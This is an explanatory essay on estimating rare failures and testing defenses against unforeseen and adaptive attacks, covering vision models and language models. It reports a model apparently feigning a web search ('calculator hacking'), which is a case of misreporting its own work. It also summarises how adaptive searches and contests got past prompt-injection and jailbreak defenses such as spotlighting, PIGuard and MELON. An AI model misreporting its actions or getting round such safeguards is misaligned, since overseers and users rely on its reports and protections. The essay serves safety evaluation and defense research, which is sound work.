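A developer who already has a pile of failure reports may want to know how likely the next one is to be of a type that nobody has reported yet. I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of cases

If 5,000 incident reports include 400 types that appear only once, the chance that the next report will be of a new type is about 400/5,000, or 8 percent. This estimate comes from setting aside each report in turn and checking whether the other 4,999 include another of its type. Exactly 400 of the reports have no match. If the reports are independent, the one set aside is statistically equivalent to a new report, so new reports should lack a match at about the same rate.

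The estimate does not show how many types are missing or how much harm they would do. It also depends on how finely the reports are sorted. A clerk who files "did not stop for a school bus" and "did not stop for an ambulance" together under "did not stop" will have fewer types seen once, and so a lower estimate from the same incidents. The spam developers of 2001 had a similar choice of detail, since they could predict "some new product" or, more specifically, decks of playing cards.

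### Why rare types keep coming

The 8 percent shrinks as reports accumulate, at a rate that depends on how common the rare types are. If there were 1,000 types, all equally common, every additional 2,300 reports would cut the chance of a new type by a factor of ten, and the list would soon be complete.

Now suppose instead that the number of types is infinite, and that the i-th most common has a probability proportional to 1/i². After n cases, the developer has probably seen the types whose probability is well above 1/n, which are roughly the first √n. The remaining types have a combined probability of about 0.69/√n, which is 6.9 percent after 100 cases, 0.69 percent after 10,000 and 0.069 percent after a million. Each tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data, or 1,000 times as much if the probabilities fall more slowly, as 1/i^1.5. The 5,000 reports would fit a slower decline like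 this, since under the 1/i² rule they should contain only about 50 types seen once, not 400.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, used two imaginary cars to explain how a heavy tail affects road testing. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, its developers see every type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Its developers see only about 1 percent of them in a billion miles, and after they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

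Both teams would log about 1,000 surprises, so they could not tell from the total which car they had. They could tell from the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on how many types appear only once. Hardly any would appear only once in the log of the car with 100 types. About 990 would in the other car's log, so the estimated chance that its next surprise is of a new type would be 99 percent.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide about real roads. The example assumes that each repair removes only one type of surprise. A system would do better if it learned something general from each repair, and worse if it learned nothing. On the latter possibility, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

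As the same article points out, a heavy tail is likely because ordinary things combine. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a thousand ordinary things make almost 500,000 pairs. Koopman had already concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make self-driving cars safe enough, and that they would also need a way to detect when something unexpected had happened.

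### Forecasting a model's worst answer

All these methods count failures, so they can miss tests that nearly failed. A language model's output is partly random, so a model can refuse the same question 9,999 times and then give a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behavior. They used a small set of test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the far larger number of queries a model would receive in use.

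One method converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line and extends it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect a nearly straight line for many distributions.

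Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and then to 1.8. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 percent, even if no test query produced a harmful answer.

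Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, including smaller test sets, their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error by engineering standards, but a developer who has seen no failures has few other ways to estimate how likely they are.

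For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because finding the probability of any harmful answer requires asking the same question many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that repeated asking can reveal harmful answers that a single attempt misses. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful questions once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

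Angell and colleagues cut the number of answers needed to estimate the probability of a harmful one by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. One question had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while a paraphrase of it had a 19 percent chance.

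Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among 70 percent of their paraphrased questions well from estimates for the other 30 percent. But they split the questions at random, so the two parts were bound to be similar. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones's method on messages labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The method requires the line to stay straight far beyond the test data. It also requires the test set to include the kinds of query that produce the worst results in use, and a random sample from the right distribution can easily miss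 a rare kind.

They designed their main experiment around such a gap. They told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts meant to extract it, of which 0.32 percent were attacks that a computer had optimized against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 representing real use usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the test scores therefore described only the milder prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can forecast rare failures from common prompts alone when the model's behavior on those prompts reveals little about how it handles rare ones, which is the same problem Ben-David's learner had with the even-numbered points.

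They therefore retrained the model so that its worst scores would fall on the line, which cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game. But the training used examples of the rare attacks, so developers still need to know what kinds of attack to include.

One can also choose a source of prompts and estimate failure rates for that source alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models would give extremely long answers to prompts generated from random numbers. Their method breaks a small probability into larger ones. To estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance, it could find the worst tenth of the prompts, generate more like them, find the worst tenth of those, and do this once more. The method needed as few as 200 answers from a model, but the results varied substantially with the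 source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test queries resemble those a model will get after release by taking them from its own users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that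 assumption in 8.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what people asked mattered much less. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when they replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones.

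They also estimated how common a type of misbehavior missing from their list could be. An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies after release found no new type, so they concluded that no unlisted type occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies. The rule of three would give 0.0004 percent for a single type that never appeared. Their bound is looser because they assumed the audit could be trusted to notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unlisted types. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5 percent, each type must have at most a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an average of 20 appearances. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives the 0.003 percent.

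This puts a bound on what a list leaves out, and few developers have published one. But the bound assumes that the audit never overlooks a type that appears ten times, and the main evidence for that is a retrospective test in which the audit caught calculator hacking. At a billion replies a day, a type just below the bound would still occur almost 30,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

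### Repeating one mistake

An attacker can make a low failure rate nearly irrelevant without designing any special inputs. Goodfellow's 2019 paper examines what Gilmer and colleagues had called the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then submits that input repeatedly.

Goodfellow applies it to a classifier with a 2 percent error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 inputs, the size of the test set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The first mistake takes 1/0.02 = 50 tries on average. The attacker repeats it for the remaining 9,950, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. Its error rate on the test set was 2 percent, and under attack it is over 99 percent. In general, with error rate r and m inputs, the share of failures is about

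(m − 1/r) / m

Setting the share of failures to 5 percent with m = 10,000 gives an r of roughly 1 in 10,000, which is Goodfellow's figure for the error rate the classifier would need. That is too lenient, because the formula uses the average wait for a first mistake. Attackers who find a mistake early raise the average share of failures, and those who find none within m tries can't fully offset this, because their share can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding a mistake within 10,000 tries, often early on, and the expected share of failures is about 37 percent. Keeping the expected share to 5 percent requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

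By the rule of three, a developer needs 300,000 tests without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. A developer who stops after 10,000 error-free tests can rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the attack would still make about 68 percent of inputs fail.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended lowering the error rate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow objects that for any r above zero, the share of failures approaches 100 percent as m grows, so a better classifier only delays the attacker. On many tasks even the best possible classifier would probably err more than once in 10,000 inputs, because some inputs are ambiguous. Adversarial training does not help either, since it generally leaves the error rate on unaltered inputs unchanged or raises it.

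Randomizing a model's answers slows the attack but doesn't stop it. A mistake may not repeat, so the attacker has to track how often each input fails. But if the correct answer to some input is not the model's most likely answer, the model gets that input wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can keep using that input. Letting a fixed model abstain on doubtful inputs lowers r, but not to zero, and the attack works on the remaining mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues' method avoids this because it examines a whole batch before deciding what to reject.

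The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With ten possible answers, Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance of getting that answer by dividing the error rate by ten, so the attacker needs 500 tries instead of 50. A speech recognizer can output so many sentences that waiting for a chosen one is hopeless. But a spammer needs only the answer "legitimate", and a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot may accept any of many harmful replies.

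Against an attacker, the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are more reliable than an average failure rate. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among n random queries, which is the success rate of an attacker who tries n such queries and then keeps using the best one. However, they did not test attackers who adjust their queries to the model, and such queries no longer come from the distribution that the test set represents.

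### A model that keeps moving

Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and proposed models that keep changing while in use. Goodfellow's simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input it has received and abstains if it receives the same one again. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input that was misclassified, and searching for new mistakes succeeds no more often than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

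Goodfellow offered this defense only to show that a changing model can do something no fixed model can, and it has obvious weaknesses. Many people legitimately receive the same newsletter, so a spam filter that abstained on every repeat would hold back ordinary mail. An attacker could slightly alter each copy, so the defender would also have to recognize near-copies. Goodfellow expected a workable defense to combine several measures, such as asking people to label suspicious inputs and limiting each user's queries. For example, an attacker who needs 50 tries would have to open three accounts if each were limited to 20 queries.

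An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid the memory by finding 10,000 different inputs that the copy gets wrong and submitting each of them once. The model then gets every input wrong. Goodfellow hoped that later models would change so unpredictably that a stolen copy would soon be out of date, but did not know how to build such a model.

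## Experiments with attack types left out of training

Statistical estimates of how well a defense works are no longer justified when attackers switch to something that the test data did not contain. Experimenters can simulate such a switch by training a defense on some types of attack and testing it on others, which stand in for the attacks that nobody listed. The gap between its performance on the types used in training and on those left out measures how much the defense depends on having trained on the type of attack it faces.

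### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test of this kind for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They used photographs of 100 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and trained 48 models on attacked pictures with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Each model trained against one of eight attacks at one strength.

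Most earlier research had used two of the eight, called L∞ and L2. An L∞ attack may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 out of 255 brightness levels. An L2 attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the others. Kang and colleagues let developers train against these two and kept the other six for testing. Of those six, one limits the sum of all the pixel changes, one warps the picture, one alters its compressed JPEG form, and three add fog, snow or patterned noise.

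In this test, a program adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes until the model gives a wrong answer. Random snow had little effect on the models, and light snow adjusted by the program caused more errors than heavy random snow.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a plain average of accuracies would be hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each model with models trained against the very attack in question:

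score = 100 × (model's accuracy, summed over six strengths) / (best accuracy of models trained against that attack, summed over the same strengths)

If the specially trained models average 60 percent and the tested model averages 30 percent, the tested model's score is 50. Testing at six strengths guards against a misleading result from a weak attack. One model trained against L2 seemed robust to mild warping but failed when the warping was strong.

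A model with ordinary training scored 7.3 against L∞ and averaged 14.0 on the six reserved attacks. Training against L∞ changes of up to 8 levels raised these scores to 82.6 and 42.2, so some of the protection carried over to attacks left out of training. Training against changes of up to 32 levels raised the L∞ score to 88.1 but lowered the average on the reserved attacks to 31.8. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 79.8 to 70.8 percent. A developer who tested only against L∞ would have thought the model trained on changes of up to 32 levels was better protected than the one trained on changes of up to 8.

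The best average from training against L2 was 50.7. Training against both L2 and L∞ took twice as much computing and reached 50.9. Models trained against one of the reserved attacks scored above 80 on that attack, and often above 90, so knowing the right attack in advance added at least 30 points.

### More attacks and larger models

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues assembled nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. They chose eight for the main test, including one that overlays a wood grain and one that overlays colored polygons, and left the other eleven for developers to tune their defenses with. They replaced the relative score with the percentage of pictures that a model still labels correctly, averaged over the eight attacks at medium strength. The table gives their results for six models, and the last column shows each model's result on the worst of the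 eight attacks.

| Model | Unaltered photographs | L∞ attack | Average of eight reserved attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against L∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
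| ViT-base, trained against L∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and the other models in the table are newer. DINOv2, trained on a very large set of unlabeled photographs, did best on the reserved attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large got every picture wrong under the L∞ attack but did better on the reserved attacks than the ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞. Success against the familiar attack is therefore a poor guide to success against others, although Kaufmann and colleagues found some correlation between the two. Even the best model in the table got more than 70% of the pictures wrong.

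Deliberate defenses still helped. On CIFAR-10, combining adversarial training with a method that mixes complex patterns into the training images raised average accuracy on the attacks left out of training from 37.3 to 45.1 percent.

Adversarial training protects CLIP just as narrowly. CLIP matches images with text, and language models that read images often use it as a component. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that versions of CLIP trained against L∞ changes stayed vulnerable to L2 changes and to conspicuous patches on the image.

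### How different a new attack has to be

The result of such a test depends on how closely the attacks left out of training resemble the ones used in it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) covers a single attack type, adversarial patches, and compares detectors' results on patches used in training with their results on other patches. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 models on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The models also resisted patterns with a different structure, but not patterns in different colors. Six people shown such pictures named the objects correctly more than 93 percent of the time, however opaque the pattern was.

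A developer might list all these pictures under "geometric patterns" and consider that entry covered. Sorting incident reports for the Good–Turing estimate raises the same difficulty. Here the experiment shows which differences affect the model, and a person would probably not have guessed that color had more effect than shape.

Detectors of attacked images show a similar pattern. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. CLIP scores how well each description fits, and a small network looks for unusual patterns in those scores and in how they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. They trained the network on one attack, PGD, which refines an L∞-bounded change to the image step by step, and tested it on four others.

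The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across three image collections and three versions of CLIP, the AUC on the four unseen attacks ranged from 90.1 to 99.8 percent.

Some of those attacks are similar to PGD, however. One adds momentum to PGD, and another, AutoAttack, is a set of attacks that normally includes improved versions of PGD. The attack least like PGD bends the image instead of changing its colors. On bent images, detectors trained on PGD had an average AUC of 92.8 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for detectors trained on bent images. The PGD-trained detectors therefore ranked a clean image as more suspicious than a bent one in about 7 percent of pairs, while the others did so in 0.4 percent.

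### Training without any attacks

A detector that never trains on attacks cannot overfit to particular ones. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for models that answer questions about images. It uses the model's internal activity, which passes through many layers before the model answers.

For each layer of the model, Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that did not disguise their purpose. The classifiers turn each request into a list of probabilities that it is unsafe, one per layer. They then trained an autoencoder network to compress and reconstruct these lists, using only 320 harmless requests. Because the autoencoder has learned only what lists for harmless requests look like, it reconstructs other lists badly, and a large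 error counts as a sign of an attack. The probabilities for jailbreaks typically fell between those for harmless and undisguised harmful requests, so the attacks had hidden the harmful purpose only partly.

Across six kinds of jailbreak, the detector's average AUC was between 97 and 98 percent on each of the three models tested, and its worst single result was 88 percent. Rival methods that relied on hand-written rules were far less consistent. On the same model, one such method, GradSafe, had an AUC of 99 percent for one jailbreak and 3 percent for another. An AUC of 3 percent means it nearly always rated the harmless requests as more suspicious than the attacks.

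A detector with an AUC of 98 percent can still raise many false alarms. Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 90 percent of a sample of harmless requests fell below, so about a tenth of similar harmless requests would be flagged. The harmless test requests also came from a different collection than the attacks, so a detector might partly be picking up differences between the collections. Liang and colleagues did test unusual harmless requests, and the suspicion scores stayed low.

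### A stronger attacker than the defender assumed

Benchmarks show that protection carries over to some attacks better than to others, but they don't explain why. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) offers a formal account. The defender trains against a source threat model S, which gives each picture x a set S(x) of altered versions that an attacker may submit. The real attacker has a larger set T(x) that contains S(x). For example, a malware author who learns a new way to alter an app can still use the old ways. Even hardened malware detectors weaken as attackers gain capabilities.

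Let L_S be the model's average loss when the attacker submits the worst picture in S(x), and L_T the average loss when the attacker submits the worst in T(x). The second can't be lower than the first, and the defender would like to know how much higher it could be. Dai and colleagues answered with a quantity they call variation:

V(h, T) = average over pictures x of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), for any x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

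Here h(x) is the list of numbers the model computes from a picture x. In the main experiments, these were its final scores for each possible label. Variation measures how far an attacker can move those numbers by switching between permitted versions of the same picture.

Because S(x) lies inside T(x), the worst picture in each set belongs to T(x). The model's numbers for these two pictures therefore differ by no more than the largest distance in the definition. If the loss changes by at most c for each unit of change in the numbers, then

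L_T − L_S ≤ c × V(h, T)

A defender who does not know T cannot calculate V(h, T), but can calculate V(h, S). This helps if low variation over the known attacks guarantees low variation over the unknown ones. The link is exact when h(x) is a single weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, and the attacker may make L2 changes of size up to ε. The variation is then 2ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, so doubling ε doubles the variation. But if the defender assumes no attack, S(x) contains only the unaltered picture, so the variation over S is zero for every model and cannot be used to estimate the variation over T.

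Dai and colleagues proved, for linear models facing L∞ and L2 attacks, that variation over a smaller set of attacks is linked to variation over a larger set. They did not prove this for neural networks, but measured it in 315 saved versions of networks for each of the two source attacks. Variation over the larger set never exceeded a modest multiple of variation over the smaller one. All these measurements used L∞ and L2 attacks, so they do not show that the link extends to warping or snow.

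### What penalizing variation gained

The theory suggests variation regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to V(h, S) to the training loss. Dai and colleagues tested it on networks trained against small L2 or L∞ changes. They counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood the attack used in training as well as larger L2 or L∞ changes, warping and recoloring.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network trained against L2 attacks got 0.3 percent of attacked pictures right without the penalty and 11.8 percent with it. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 88.5 to 85.2 percent. When the same network was trained against L∞ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 2.5 to 12.6 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures further, from 82.8 to 72.9 percent. The relative gains are large, but attackers with the wider choice still succeeded on about seven pictures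 in eight.

The penalty helped less when the training attack was already broad. Dai and colleagues also trained networks against any change that was small by a computed measure of visual similarity. With a tight limit on the change, the penalty raised accuracy under the combined attacks from 2.1 to 24.9 percent. With a limit twice as loose, it raised accuracy only from 27.8 to 28.8 percent. When Kaufmann and colleagues combined the penalty with the same kind of training, average accuracy on their own reserved attacks rose from 26.2 to 29.5 percent.

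The assumption that the new attack includes the old one is often false, since an attacker who can warp a picture may not be able to change individual pixels. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by comparing each attacked picture with the unaltered one. Its bound on the difference in loss between two attacks depends on the sum of how far each attack can move the model's scores. A defender can add a training penalty that directly reduces the old attack's part of the sum, but can only hope that the new attack's part shrinks with it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments it did for warping, since networks trained against L2 attacks with the penalty resisted warping better than those trained without it.

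### From artificial damage to new photographs

Developers who worry about natural shifts must make a similar choice about test data. They can cheaply add computer-generated noise, blur or fog to photographs they already have. New photographs from a different source are more like the inputs the model will receive in use, but they cost more to collect and label. If models that withstand artificial damage also handled new photographs well, the cheaper test would be enough.

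In 2020 Rohan Taori, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes in images mostly does not carry over to newly collected images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some artificial and some made of newly collected images. Models that do better on the original test photographs usually also do better on new ones, so the researchers checked whether each model beat the accuracy that this trend predicted. For example, if models with 76 percent accuracy on the original photographs usually get 63 percent on the new ones, a specially trained model with those same scores has gained nothing on the new photographs from its training, even if it handles artificial fog well. Most of the methods that researchers had proposed did not beat the trend. The main exception was training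 on larger and more varied collections of images, which still did not help on every shift.

A year later, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported some exceptions in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Artificially altering the training photographs helped models recognize objects in drawings and paintings, which change an object's texture but mostly keep its shape. It did not help with photographs from other parts of the world, and no method they tested helped consistently across all the shifts.

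Robustness to natural shifts also doesn't guarantee robustness to attackers. Kang and colleagues tested a model trained on about a billion images, the kind of training that did best on natural shifts. Its average score on their six reserved attacks was 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone and 50.7 for the best model trained against L2 attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with two of the artificial alterations that had helped with drawings. Under their reserved attacks, it labeled 1.8 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 1.6 percent for the ordinary version.

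How the models ranked depended more on whether the distortions were chosen by search than on how the pictures looked. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied their own distortions with random settings, the same models did well as on a standard test of artificial noise and weather. When a program searched for the most damaging settings, the ranking resembled the one under L∞ and L2 attacks.

Models trained on more images are somewhat more robust to image alterations that aren't tailored to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on a mixture of geometric patterns, noise, added objects, weather effects and artistic images. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images. Their fitted line falls from about 36 percent at 1.2 million images to 23 percent at 22 billion. Models trained on more images also tended to be larger, so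 this trend does not isolate the effect of the data.

### How far a reserved attack can stand in for an unlisted one

The experimenters already knew every attack in these benchmarks, so their results show how models handle attacks left out of training, not attacks that nobody could have foreseen. Poor performance on these known attacks is strong evidence that a defense is too narrow, but good performance is weaker evidence that it is broad enough, because attacks that nobody has thought of may be quite different. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their six attacks are not exhaustive.

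The attacks in a benchmark also share features that reflect how researchers work more than what attackers do. All nineteen in the revised version distort an existing photograph using a formula that lets a program calculate the most damaging adjustment, so none of them would produce Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag.

Eight attacks would be a small sample even if they had been drawn at random from everything attackers might try. DINOv2's accuracy on the eight ranged from 14 to 46 percent. If we treat them as a random sample and assume accuracy is roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for its average accuracy over all such attacks is about 16 to 39 percent. For a single new attack, the interval is zero to about 62 percent, which is too wide to help a developer much with planning.

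Averaging accuracy across attacks also assumes that the attacker picks an attack type without regard to the model. Kaufmann and colleagues define robustness to unforeseen attacks as expected accuracy over a distribution of attackers, and their benchmark weights its eight attacks equally. An attacker who can try all eight will use the one that works best. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2 percent accuracy across the eight, but its accuracy against the JPEG attack is zero.

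Attacks left out of training can still respond to the model, but only in a limited way. The program that places the snowflakes has full access to the model and searches for its weak points, but it can only place snowflakes, even after a defense learns to cope with snow. The jailbreaks that Liang and colleagues used are similarly limited, because their designers were trying to get past the model's refusals, not a detector watching its inner layers. Liang and colleagues concede that their tests cannot fully anticipate attacks aimed at those layers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did let attacks take their detector into account in a separate experiment with its own procedure, where the detector's AUC was between 77 and 86 percent.

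## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defense

The attacks in a fixed test set usually come from people trying to get past some other model. Developers can train on those attacks and adjust a defense until nearly all of them fail. They can't prepare this way for an adaptive attacker, who studies the finished defense and changes the attack to get past it.

Even an attacker with no new ideas succeeds more often than in a fixed test, because the attacker can keep repeating a single known attack that works, as in Goodfellow's example of the repeated mistake. If all the known attacks fail, the attacker can modify the ones that came closest to working.

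Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, following a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883. Designs tend to leak, and replacing a secret key is much faster than replacing a whole design. The assumption also makes test results easier to interpret, since a defense that holds only while attackers are ignorant of it may fail as soon as one of them learns how it works.

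### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. The designers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

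Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on known attacks, and four use a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The last two rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

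Nasr and colleagues looked for attacks in four ways, with different access and budgets:

- A gradient-based search, which needs the model's internal numbers. They used it on only one defense.
- A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. It received the methods section of the paper describing each defense and had 32 sessions of five tries for each target.
- A search that kept a pool of candidate attacks and had a language model rewrite them. It had up to 800 tries per target and could see a detector's confidence score.
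- A contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the AI system's actions but didn't know whether a defense was running.

The reinforcement learner got past Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains the model to resist jailbreaks, on every request. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but the rewriting search succeeded 96 percent of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the detectors, still failed 71 percent of the time.

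Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the rewriting search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. But the 1 percent figure comes from spotlighting combined with a model already trained against injection, and the results varied a good deal between models. The table shows results for two of the four models on AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks in which an AI agent reads material that an attacker may have altered. The median is the number of tries up to the first success, excluding targets where the search failed.

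| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, median tries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, spotlighting made the attacker need about one extra try. On GPT-5 Mini, it cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. Testing with the fixed attack could not have revealed this benefit, because that attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defense. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

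Tests of MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden check, suggest that secrecy helps a little but does not stop most attacks. MELON runs the model a second time on a neutral task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. On a version of Meta's Llama, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about MELON and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of its design.

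The contestants beat all 40 challenges, although most of their submissions failed. Against MELON on GPT-5, for example, only 1 to 2 percent of submissions worked. One could report that result as an attack success rate of about 2 percent or, since the attacker needs only one working attack, as 100 percent. Of the 29 targets that both the contestants and the rewriting search attempted, the contestants together beat all 29, the search beat 69 percent, and the best individual who tried them all beat 75 percent. The comparison favors the contestants as a group because many people could start from different ideas, while the search ran only once per target.

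Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their rewriting search found. The designers of these defenses could therefore have foreseen the kinds of attack that beat them, if not the exact wording, so most of these failures are better evidence of inadequate testing than of unforeseeable attacks. The team did not test designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the test's attacks would have failed automatically.

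### A superhuman Go program with three defenses

In tests on language models, people can disagree about what counts as harmful and whether the model was good to begin with. The board game Go leaves less room for disagreement because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

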